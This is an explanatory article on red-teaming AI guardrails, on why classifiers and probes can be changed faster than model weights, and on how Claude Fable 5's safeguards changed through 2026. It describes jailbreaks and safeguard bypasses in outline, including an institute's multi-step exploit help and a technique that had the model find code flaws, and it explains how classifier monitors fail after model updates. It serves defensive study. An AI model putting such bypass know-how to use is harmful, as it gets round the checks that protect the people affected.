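# Red-teaming AI guardrails separately from the model, and why guardrails can change faster than model weights

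## What a deployed AI system consists of and what red-teaming tests

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software that a company runs around it. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it responds and stay the same until someone trains it again. Guardrails are components outside the model's training that check, block or reroute its inputs or outputs. Safeguards is a broader term that covers guardrails, account controls, later review of logs, and refusal training. Of these, only refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, changes the weights.

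Red-teaming means attacking such a system, usually with its developer's agreement, to find weaknesses before hostile users do. A red team can attack the model with its guardrails switched off, a single guardrail, or the whole system as users encounter it. These exercises test different things, but their results are easy to confuse.

### The path of a request

One example is Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 as the same weights with different sets of safeguards. Suppose a network administrator asks Fable 5 to look for security weaknesses in their own company's server software.

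The user's account can affect the answer before any software reads the request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that verifies its customers' identities, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" and programmes that give verified security and life-science organisations fewer restrictions. An administrator whose employer belongs to such a programme may get an answer that a stranger would not. That decision is made outside the model's weights, but the weights can also determine how a model treats different accounts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom the company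 has flagged as potentially high-risk. The flag is stored in an account database and triggers stricter behaviour that the model learned in training.

The next component is the system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. It is plain text that the operator can rewrite without retraining the model, but it has an effect only because the weights lead the model to follow it. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with and without a system prompt on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, the interface that developers' programs use, and with no system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 96.94% of the requests. On the claude.ai website, with a near-final version of the site's system prompt, it responded harmlessly to 98.51%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0.01% to 0.49%.

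An input classifier then labels the request as allowed or blocked. For cybersecurity, Fable 5 does this in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text), screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier, a separate language model, and the two classifiers' results together determine whether the request is blocked. "Before the model" is a loose description of this check, because the probe can't read activations until the model is running. The outcome depends on the classifiers' training data and on how cautiously the company has set them, both of which are separate from the main model's weights. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results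 and stored memory, so a document in the server's code folder could trigger a block.

If the request passes, the model may still decline it, and whether it does depends on its weights. Refusal rates can vary between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on a set of attempts to extract forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the gain.

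Once the model begins to answer, another classifier can check the output. The developer described in Clymer and colleagues uses an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the request that led to it. This helps because either one can look innocent alone. A list of network addresses, for example, means little without the user's request. The check can stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any text that has already arrived. Like the input classifier, this classifier is separate from the main model's weights.

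When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, a fallback model, which is less capable than the main one, takes over the conversation by default. The choice of fallback depends on the topic. At the latest update of Anthropic's help page, Opus 5 took over blocked biology requests and Opus 4.8 took over blocked offensive cybersecurity requests. Through the API, a blocked request fails unless the developer has asked for a fallback, and Anthropic recommends against using one for some categories, such as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. The routing rule is not part of any model's weights, but the model that finally answers the user has its own weights, refusal training and guardrails, any of which may produce another refusal.

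The last layer is the review of logs after the model has answered. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), introduced a requirement to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that are spread across many requests and look harmless one at a time. Log review cannot take back an answer, but it can lead to a suspended account and supply examples for the next version of a classifier.

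### Errors and attacks

A guardrail can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or allow a request it should have blocked, which is a miss. Suppose a school puts a filter on a homework assistant to stop it from writing whole essays. The filter produces a false positive if it blocks a pupil's question about what the word "essay" means, and a miss if a pupil asks for a few linked paragraphs and receives a finished essay.

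Gabe Goodhart, a software architect at IBM, told IBM Think that a request to Fable 5 for a rigorous security audit of a software project went instead to Opus 4.8, which found several significant problems. From the user's side this was a false positive, but the classifier may well have done what its makers intended. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks a large fraction of low-risk security requests, including searches for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. It calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin, and accepts blocking them so that fewer harmful requests get through.

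A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should block, but companies use the word differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses it for techniques that bypass a model's safeguards in general, and the company's system card includes custom software and teams of cooperating AI agents as well as prompts. OpenAI's card for Astra defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that get around refusal training. OpenAI tests them on the main model without the safeguards used in production, and states that this measures only one layer. The jailbreak rates in the two companies' cards therefore can't be compared to see which product is harder to misuse.

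Most jailbreaks unlock one task and need rework for the next. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, and developers fear it most because an attacker can reuse it at each step of an attack. Definitions also differ here, so a report that none was found can mean different things. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure that is automatic, or trivial for a person to carry out, and that yields the same response as unrestricted access would. By that standard, a technique that worked on every request but degraded the answers would not count. It could count under Anthropic's definition, which requires only that a technique unblock most or all cybersecurity tasks at once.

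"Red team" also has two meanings. In Clymer and colleagues' paper, it is a group of people with an incentive to show the developer that they can evade the safeguards. Anthropic's biology "red-teamers" were specialists who explored how far the model could help with weapons development. They generally worked with a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, so they had almost no safeguards to evade. Both activities are useful, but a sentence such as "experts red-teamed the model for 20 hours" means little unless the reader knows which one took place.

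### Three objects of testing

Testing the model without its guardrails is meant to show what the model can do. If it cannhelp with a dangerous task even then, a flaw in the filter matters little for that task. However, refusal training remains in the weights when the guardrails are off, so a low score may reflect refusals as well as inability.

To test a single filter, the tester gives it harmful and harmless examples and counts misses and false positives. An input classifier can be tested this way without running the main model. Other safeguards can also be tested separately. Clymer and colleagues propose taking account bans out of the main evaluation, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. The size of that penalty comes from a second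 red team, whose only job is to get past the identity checks.

A test of the complete system, with every guardrail running, measures what a user can obtain, including anything the fallback model provides.

The ExploitBench benchmark shows how much the three answers can differ. It gives a model known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points with guardrails off. Fable 5 has the same weights, but its cybersecurity guardrails flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On most interfaces, flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8, which averaged 5.56 points. On this evidence, the product is about half as good at building browser exploits as the model without guardrails.

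The figure for the product deserves some caution, because Anthropic inferred it from the classifiers' behaviour and reported no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 in the system card. The launch announcement did include a graph of Fable 5 on cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic wrote there that the classifiers stop the model from making any progress. Opus 4.8 scores well above zero on tests of this kind, so the graph apparently leaves out the fallback model's contribution. On ExploitBench, the flags came after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model could have done some of the work before the handover. The benchmark also states its tasks openly, whereas a real attacker would try to disguise them.

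Disguise is also why testers can't simply multiply the failure rates of separate layers. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and the model behind it fails to refuse 10%. If the two failed independently, 0.5% of harmful requests would get through. But a request disguised to get past the filter may also get past the model. In the worst case, the model answers every harmful request the filter misses, and 5% get through. Finding where the actual rate falls between 0.5% and 5% requires testing the two together.

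### Where a refusal comes from

Most of these layers look alike to the user. When the administrator asks for help and does not get it, the cause could be any of those listed in the following table.

| Layer that declined | Where the decision lies | What the refusal is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Account restriction | Outside the weights | How the company rates this account |
| Input classifier | Outside the weights | What the filter catches in requests |
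| Refusal training | In the weights | The model's own behaviour, perhaps shifted by the system prompt |
| Exchange classifier | Outside the weights | What the filter catches once there is an answer to judge |
| Fallback model | In another model's weights, or in its guardrails | A different and weaker model |

Developers see a little more than ordinary users. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both reach a developer's program under the label "refusal". A second field can name the policy area of the classifier that fired, such as cybersecurity or biology, but it does not identify the stage that produced the refusal. The field is also empty for any refusal that fits no named category, so an empty field does not prove that the model itself declined.

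Fallback makes it even harder for testers to know which model they are attacking. Anthropic's apps show a notice when the switch happens and a label with the name of the model that answered. In the API, once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic may send later requests in it straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those later turns have no handover marker, because no model declined them. A tester who continues the same conversation without checking which model served each turn could attack Opus 4.8 and report the results as findings about Fable 5.

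Automated testing can go wrong in the opposite direction, by hiding refusals. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that a refused task typically scores zero by default, which looks the same as a task the model tried and failed. Testers can therefore mistake a working guardrail for a lack of skill in the model. The software can report refusals as errors instead, but testers have to turn that setting on.

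Developers can fix this by publishing, with each result, the exact combination of weights, classifiers, settings, system prompt and fallback they tested. Anthropic's card states whether each evaluation used Mythos 5 or Fable 5. OpenAI reported a perfect ExploitBench score for Astra, but noted that its results reflect a special access tier for defenders and that the default product is set up differently. Without the note, a reader would reasonably have assumed that any subscriber could get the same performance.

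## Why guardrails can be changed faster than model weights

A configuration is the exact combination of weights, guardrails and settings that a company runs at a given time. Some parts take much more work to change than others. An engineer can move a classifier's threshold by editing one number, whereas further training of the main model can alter its answers on any task, including ones the training wasn't meant to affect. The table below lists six kinds of change, roughly from least work to most.

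| Change | What the developer has to build | What needs rechecking | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Nothing beyond a new number | Misses and false positives at the new setting | Restore the old number |
| Rule or system prompt | A text pattern or some new wording | For a rule, the requests it matches; for a system prompt, the model's answers in general | Restore the old text |
| Policy text that a classifier reads | A revised written policy | Whether the classifier applies the new text and still applies the rest | Restore the old policy |
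| Retrained probe | Labelled examples, activations from the current weights, a new threshold | Misses and false positives on every kind of traffic | Restore the old probe, provided the weights are still the same |
| Retrained classifier | Usually more labelled examples, a longer training run, a new threshold | The same errors, plus running cost and delay | Redeploy the old classifier |
| Further training of the main model | Training data and a run on the largest model in the system | Behaviour on all tasks, then the probes and the complete system | Redeploy the old weights together with their matching probes |

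The order is only approximate, since rewriting a long policy can take more effort than training a small probe.

### Changes that need no training

Most classifiers produce a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, because it doesn't make the classifier better at telling them apart. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for probes that detect cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini models. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates on a set of validation prompts. Blocking an ordinary request had a weight of 50, missing an attack had a weight of 5, and blocking a harmless security question that resembles an attack had a weight of 2. They weighted ordinary requests so heavily because real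 attacks are very rare. A higher weight on missed attacks would probably have given the same probe a lower threshold, without any retraining.

A rule can be as simple as a text pattern that blocks every request matching it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such patterns from examples of known jailbreaks and refine them against harmless prompts. With just one example of each attack strategy, the patterns cut the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold. They did noticeably worse on altered versions of the same attacks, as one would expect from a method that matches wording.

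New wording in the system prompt is just as easy to add but harder to check, because the main model processes it with every request. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Fable 5 refused more harmless requests with a system prompt than without one.

An ordinary classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labelled under it, so a new policy requires new labels and another training run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable classifiers that instead read the policy along with a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and can update its policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches,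 safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than those that reason from a written policy.

A classifier that can read a new policy may still fail to apply it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with policies averaging 16 to 33 rules, and asked them to name every rule that each conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found the exact set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 2.0% when the policy included exceptions and conditions, and to 0.2% when it also used invented concepts. These figures exaggerate how often a production filter would go wrong, because it usually only has to decide whether to block or allow, which is much easier. The model also did far better when it was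 given one rule at a time with the relevant context, reaching 42.3% on policies with exceptions. Developers can therefore recover much of the loss by splitting a policy into separate checks, but they have to run the classifier many more times.

*LPG* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether an edit takes effect. The researchers took conversations that broke a policy and deleted only the broken rules from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised in reading policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. *SingGuard* (2026) suggests a likely reason. Guardrail models often learn a shortcut from surface features of the content to a fixed label, and a new policy in the prompt does not remove it, so a classifier can keep enforcing the old policy after a developer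 publishes a new one.

### Training a probe or a classifier

To train a probe, developers run labelled examples through the main model, store the activations, and fit a small set of numbers that separates harmful examples from harmless ones. The trained probe then takes little computation to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters (another word for weights). The paper assumes 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe has about 188,000 learned numbers. Each of these requires one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word), or about 377,000 operations per token in total. By the same rule of two operations per parameter, a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token,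 roughly 21,000 times as many.

These are running costs, which reflect a probe's small size but don't measure how much training and research it requires. Kramár and colleagues found that running and training costs can differ sharply. Their best probes matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost. But one type of probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 87.88% of the attacks in very long prompts. Training on long prompts as well reduced this to 1.34% but made training 22 times as expensive, because the stored activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory. It took the team substantial research to design probes that learned from short prompts alone and came close to the same overall accuracy.

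A classifier that is itself a language model usually needs more data. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained one to read a model's answer as it appears and stop it when it turns harmful. They started with 478,532 labelled responses, but the classifier mostly learned to judge the user's prompt and ignore the answer. When they gave it a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then built another 106,043 examples around its mistakes and trained it again, which removed 38% of its false positives. The flaw would have been easy to miss without matched pairs, because harmful prompts and harmful answers occur together in most training data.

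Before a new classifier starts blocking users, a company can run it in a shadow trial, where it scores real traffic without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and their system flagged 0.05% of requests. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of traffic, because 1,000 requests would produce only 0.5 flags on average, while 100,000 would produce about 50. A developer can shorten the trial to deploy sooner, but will then know less about which users the classifier would block by mistake.

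### Why the main model takes longer

Guardrails can change faster partly because they are cheaper to update. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is so slow and expensive that the safety training in deployed models often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier is much smaller, so its developers can afford to update it far more often.

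The larger difference is what needs testing after a change. A new input classifier changes which requests reach the main model, but not how the model answers the ones that get through. Further training changes the model itself, and the effects are hard to confine to one topic. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that training a model to be safer can make it less capable, a trade-off that an outside filter avoids by leaving the model unchanged.

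The gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers show such side effects. OpenAI made them by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models to label content under a policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) compares each classifier with its original model on tests unrelated to labelling. The larger model became better at resisting attempts to reveal its system prompt (from 0.832 to 0.993) and more accurate on ambiguous questions in a test of social bias (from 0.87 to 0.93). It became worse at keeping a forbidden phrase out of its answers (from 0.912 to 0.807), and its safety score on requests for self-harm instructions fell from 0.910 to 0.831. OpenAI could not explain why the models had generally become worse at following higher-priority instructions.

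Nobody could have predicted these changes from the purpose of the training, so OpenAI had to rerun its tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors, bias and performance in 14 languages. It did not repeat its worst-case estimates for biology and cybersecurity, reasoning that it had added no training data in either area. A developer can therefore skip some tests after further training, but it needs a reason for each one.

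### Retraining on a few examples

The *Rapid Response* study was an early experiment in repairing guardrails quickly. In 2024, Peng and colleagues argued that no defence had yet resisted every jailbreak, and that companies should also learn to detect new jailbreaks and block similar ones soon afterwards. They tested the idea on GPT-4o and two smaller models with downloadable weights, using Llama Guard 2, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, to screen each model's inputs.

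The researchers chose six known jailbreak strategies and gave the defence a few successful examples of each, in some runs only one. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same approach to different harmful requests. The researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples, the imitations and a set of harmless chats. They reset its threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, so that the classifier could not succeed simply by blocking more. Finally, they tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies and on variants it had not seen.

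After the classifier had seen one example per strategy, attacks of those kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and unseen variants less than 1/15 as often. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full number. Refusals of harmless chats rose only slightly, but the harmless chats in training and testing came from the same collection, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to it.

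The study measured speed by the number of examples rather than by time. It assumed that someone had already noticed a successful jailbreak, and noticing one may be the slowest step in practice. The researchers also warned that rapid repair suits harms that build up over many exchanges, but offers little protection when a single answer could do serious damage.

Later work supports the main result for attacks that resemble earlier ones. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from ten months of 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one.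 When they started with only one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach that false positive rate.

It also failed on new kinds of attack. It caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers in two families of machine-generated jailbreaks that were absent from its training data. A slower method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. Piet and colleagues suggest using the slower method to find new attacks, which analysts could then add to the detector's training data. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or design jailbreaks around it, so the 99.7% figure may be too optimistic for a well-known product.

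Yang and colleagues built a much smaller classifier, with 137 million parameters, that looks for unfamiliar prompts and updates itself on them. It reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two update steps, although the slowest case took 38, and it stayed accurate on familiar prompts. The number of update steps, like the number of examples in *Rapid Response*, is a poor guide to calendar time, which also includes collecting data, checking results and getting approval to release.

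### Where the speed advantage runs out

Probes are less independent of the main model than other guardrails because a probe is fitted to the activations it was trained on. If a new model has layers of a different size, the old probe cannot run on it. If the size is the same, the probe will run but may read the wrong signal. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes lost accuracy when researchers fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still in the model but in a different place.

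Some updates don't break a probe. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), an old threshold's false positive rate stayed within a factor of two when Qwen2.5-7B went from its base version to its instruction-following version. But in the same study, safety fine-tuning shifted the probes' error rates more than the same amount of general fine-tuning did. A patch that teaches the model to refuse more could therefore shift the error rates of the probe that guards it. Developers have to measure the old probe again after any change to the weights, and should expect to replace it.

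Classifiers that read only text are easier to keep when the model changes. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifier systems, one guarding Claude Opus 4 and the other Claude Sonnet 3.7. They considered the difference between the models minor because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But a new model may write differently or disguise answers in new ways, so an unchanged classifier needs testing with it.

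Companies also patch weights after release. Piet and colleagues describe providers adding known jailbreaks to their models' safety training, which pushes attackers towards new ones. Some methods reduce the computation needed by training only a small set of additional parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. However, the model's behaviour still changes, so most of the retesting is still necessary.

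This speed doesn't help once a company has published its weights for anyone to download, because whoever runs a copy can leave out the guardrails. OpenAI acknowledges this even for gpt-oss-safeguard, whose users decide "how, if at all" to act on its verdicts. The original developer can publish a better filter, but it cannot install that filter on other people's computers or recall the old weights. Refusal training is copied with the weights, but *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened it. This is why OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot while advising people not to use it as one. Developers of downloadable models have to find such problems before release because they cannot fix every copy later.

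A company that keeps control of a guardrail can loosen it as quickly as it can tighten it. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5's filters blocked the question "What is protein?" the day after launch, and the model answered it normally soon afterwards. Users can see that a false positive like this has been fixed, but they can't see whether the filters now let harmful requests through too.

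A hasty change can also break the product. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tried caught every attack in their set of very long prompts and flagged only about 1% of short, ordinary prompts, but it also flagged 82% of long, ordinary ones. A team that checked only short prompts before release would have blocked most of its users' long, ordinary prompts.

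## How Claude Fable 5's guardrails changed during 2026

Anthropic changed Fable 5's guardrails at least three times in the two months after its launch, and again with each of the two models that followed. Some of the test results it published during this period went out of date within weeks.

### The launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer guardrails, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's guardrails cautiously so that it could release the model sooner. The guardrails blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, as well as offensive cybersecurity, and passed them to Opus 4.8. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions across all users, but the rate would have been far higher for biologists than for novelists.

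Anthropic supported the launch with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. According to the Anthropic system card, participants spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The setup used the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data but fitted to Opus 4.8. In about 100,000 attempts, participants found no universal jailbreak and two narrower ones, each for one fairly simple task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Opus 4.8 is a reasonable stand-in for testing the shared classifier, but a poorer one for testing the probe and the refusal training, which differ between the models.

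The UK's AI Security Institute red-teamed Fable 5 with its final cybersecurity guardrails in place. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably to the end. Anthropic therefore knew at launch that experts could get some help from Fable 5 that the guardrails were meant to block.

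### The hidden restrictions

Fable 5 also launched with restrictions on requests to develop frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the system card's original wording, in which Anthropic wrote that users would not see these restrictions. Instead of switching to another model, Fable 5 would become less effective through methods such as altered prompts, steering vectors (numbers added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour) or fine-tuning of a small set of parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

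On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the hidden restrictions with a classifier that visibly hands such requests to an Opus model. This made Fable 5 easier to test, because under the original design a tester who received a poor answer could not have known whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. Fine-tuning would also have made the guardrail harder to separate from the model, because requests sent to a fine-tuned variant would no longer have gone to the same weights as Mythos 5.

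### The suspension

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) wrote that the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House was worried about China's access to the model. Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's guardrails. Both descriptions could fit the same event, since anyone who gets past Fable 5's guardrails reaches the weights it shares with Mythos 5. But "access to Mythos 5" suggests that the jailbreak unlocked all of the model's capabilities,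 which Anthropic disputed.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

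Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little new information. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in the report, and a harder target might have shown a difference between Fable 5 and the other models. The guardrail still failed to block requests it was supposed to block. Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed about which of these facts should decide whether a model stays on the market. The government's letter contained no technical details, so outsiders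 have had to reconstruct its reasoning from news reports and Anthropic's account.

Anthropic also argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the standard, nearly all new releases would stop, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses. This objection is weaker because models are not equally dangerous. A government could reasonably demand more of a model that is far better than its rivals at building exploits, and Anthropic itself had given Fable 5 stricter guardrails than any earlier model because of this ability.

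Other outsiders had also reported jailbreaks. Anthropic replied that those disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings that offered nothing specific to Mythos, and that no jailbreak of concern had led to a harmful result. This is hard to reconcile with the UK institute getting several malicious steps out of the model, unless "harmful result" means a completed attack or one that a weaker model could not manage. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, partly to settle such arguments with agreed definitions.

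### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic responded to the bypass by training a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well it handles other techniques. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say by how much. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

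On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic has not said when it started or finished training the classifier, so it is unclear how much of Fable 5's 19 days offline was spent repairing the guardrail. During that period, Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence, comparing other models and waiting for a government decision. If work on the classifier began after the order, it took at most 18 days, and possibly far fewer.

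The dispute was partly about Fable 5's safety margin. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Requests for ransomware are prohibited. Penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with its owner's permission, is high-risk because an attacker could ask for the same help. Searches for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find are low-risk, and ordinary debugging is benign. The safety margin includes many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because a classifier can't separate the groups perfectly.

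Suppose users send 10,000 requests about security, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier might miss 10 harmful requests and block 200 harmless ones. With a wider margin, it might miss only 2 but block 900 harmless ones. Whether stopping 8 more harmful requests is worth blocking 700 more harmless ones depends on how much damage each of those 8 could do, which is why Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model.

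The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which make a request look safer to the classifier than it is. When the margin is narrow, a slight disguise may be enough to get a harmful request through, but when it is wide, the same disguise may only let through a request that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique a minor breach of the second kind because it had unlocked only routine defensive work.

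The new classifier may have caught more misuse because it recognised misuse better, because Anthropic had set it more strictly, or both. An outsider would need both versions' miss and false-positive rates on the same requests to tell which.

### Evidence that the weights stayed the same

Anthropic announced a new classifier in June but did not say whether Fable 5's weights had changed. They probably had not, because the company kept the model's name, described no fix other than the classifier, and recorded no retraining in the system card's changes of 11 and 25 June. When it released a new model in September, it used a new version number and published a full system card.

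Independent benchmarks do not establish whether Fable 5's weights changed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 at the top of its Intelligence Index at launch, four points above Opus 4.8. That test ran with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, so some answers may have come from the weaker model. It was also a single measurement, so detecting a later change in the weights would require repeating the test. Even then, a lower score in July could have meant that the stricter classifier was sending more coding tasks to Opus 4.8.

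Anthropic's own figures are indirect evidence that Fable 5's weights did not change between June and September. The company's September card gives the same harmless-response rate through the API as in June, 96.94%, with the same margin of error. A fresh test would be unlikely to match so exactly, so Anthropic probably reused the June result, which suggests it considered that result still valid. The rate on the claude.ai website rose from 98.51% to 99.54%. A change to the website's system prompt could explain the rise, but so could a revised test.

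### Fewer biology blocks in August

On 7 August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology guardrails. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students with biology. It still handed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students.

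Besides narrowing the safety margin, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology content to block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. This work took several weeks, which is a better guide to how long a careful change can take than the length of the June suspension, although both periods include work other than training.

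The 85% figure measures how much less often the guardrail intervened, not how many harmful requests got through. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology, so most of the blocked requests must have been harmless, and Anthropic could in principle have allowed many of them without letting through any dangerous ones. But if 5 of 1,000 blocked requests had been dangerous, fallbacks would have fallen by 85% whether the 850 released requests included all 5 or none. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not give a miss rate.

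### Fable 5.1

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again shared the same weights. These weights were new and trained on data up to June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The biology figure probably refers to the August reduction, because Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for the new model.

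Better classifiers contributed to the 60% fall in cybersecurity false positives, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the fall to a policy change that let users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for them in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. It is still not allowed to write exploits. Finding flaws in source code was most of what Amazon's technique had achieved in June, so the new policy allows much of the behaviour that preceded the suspension.

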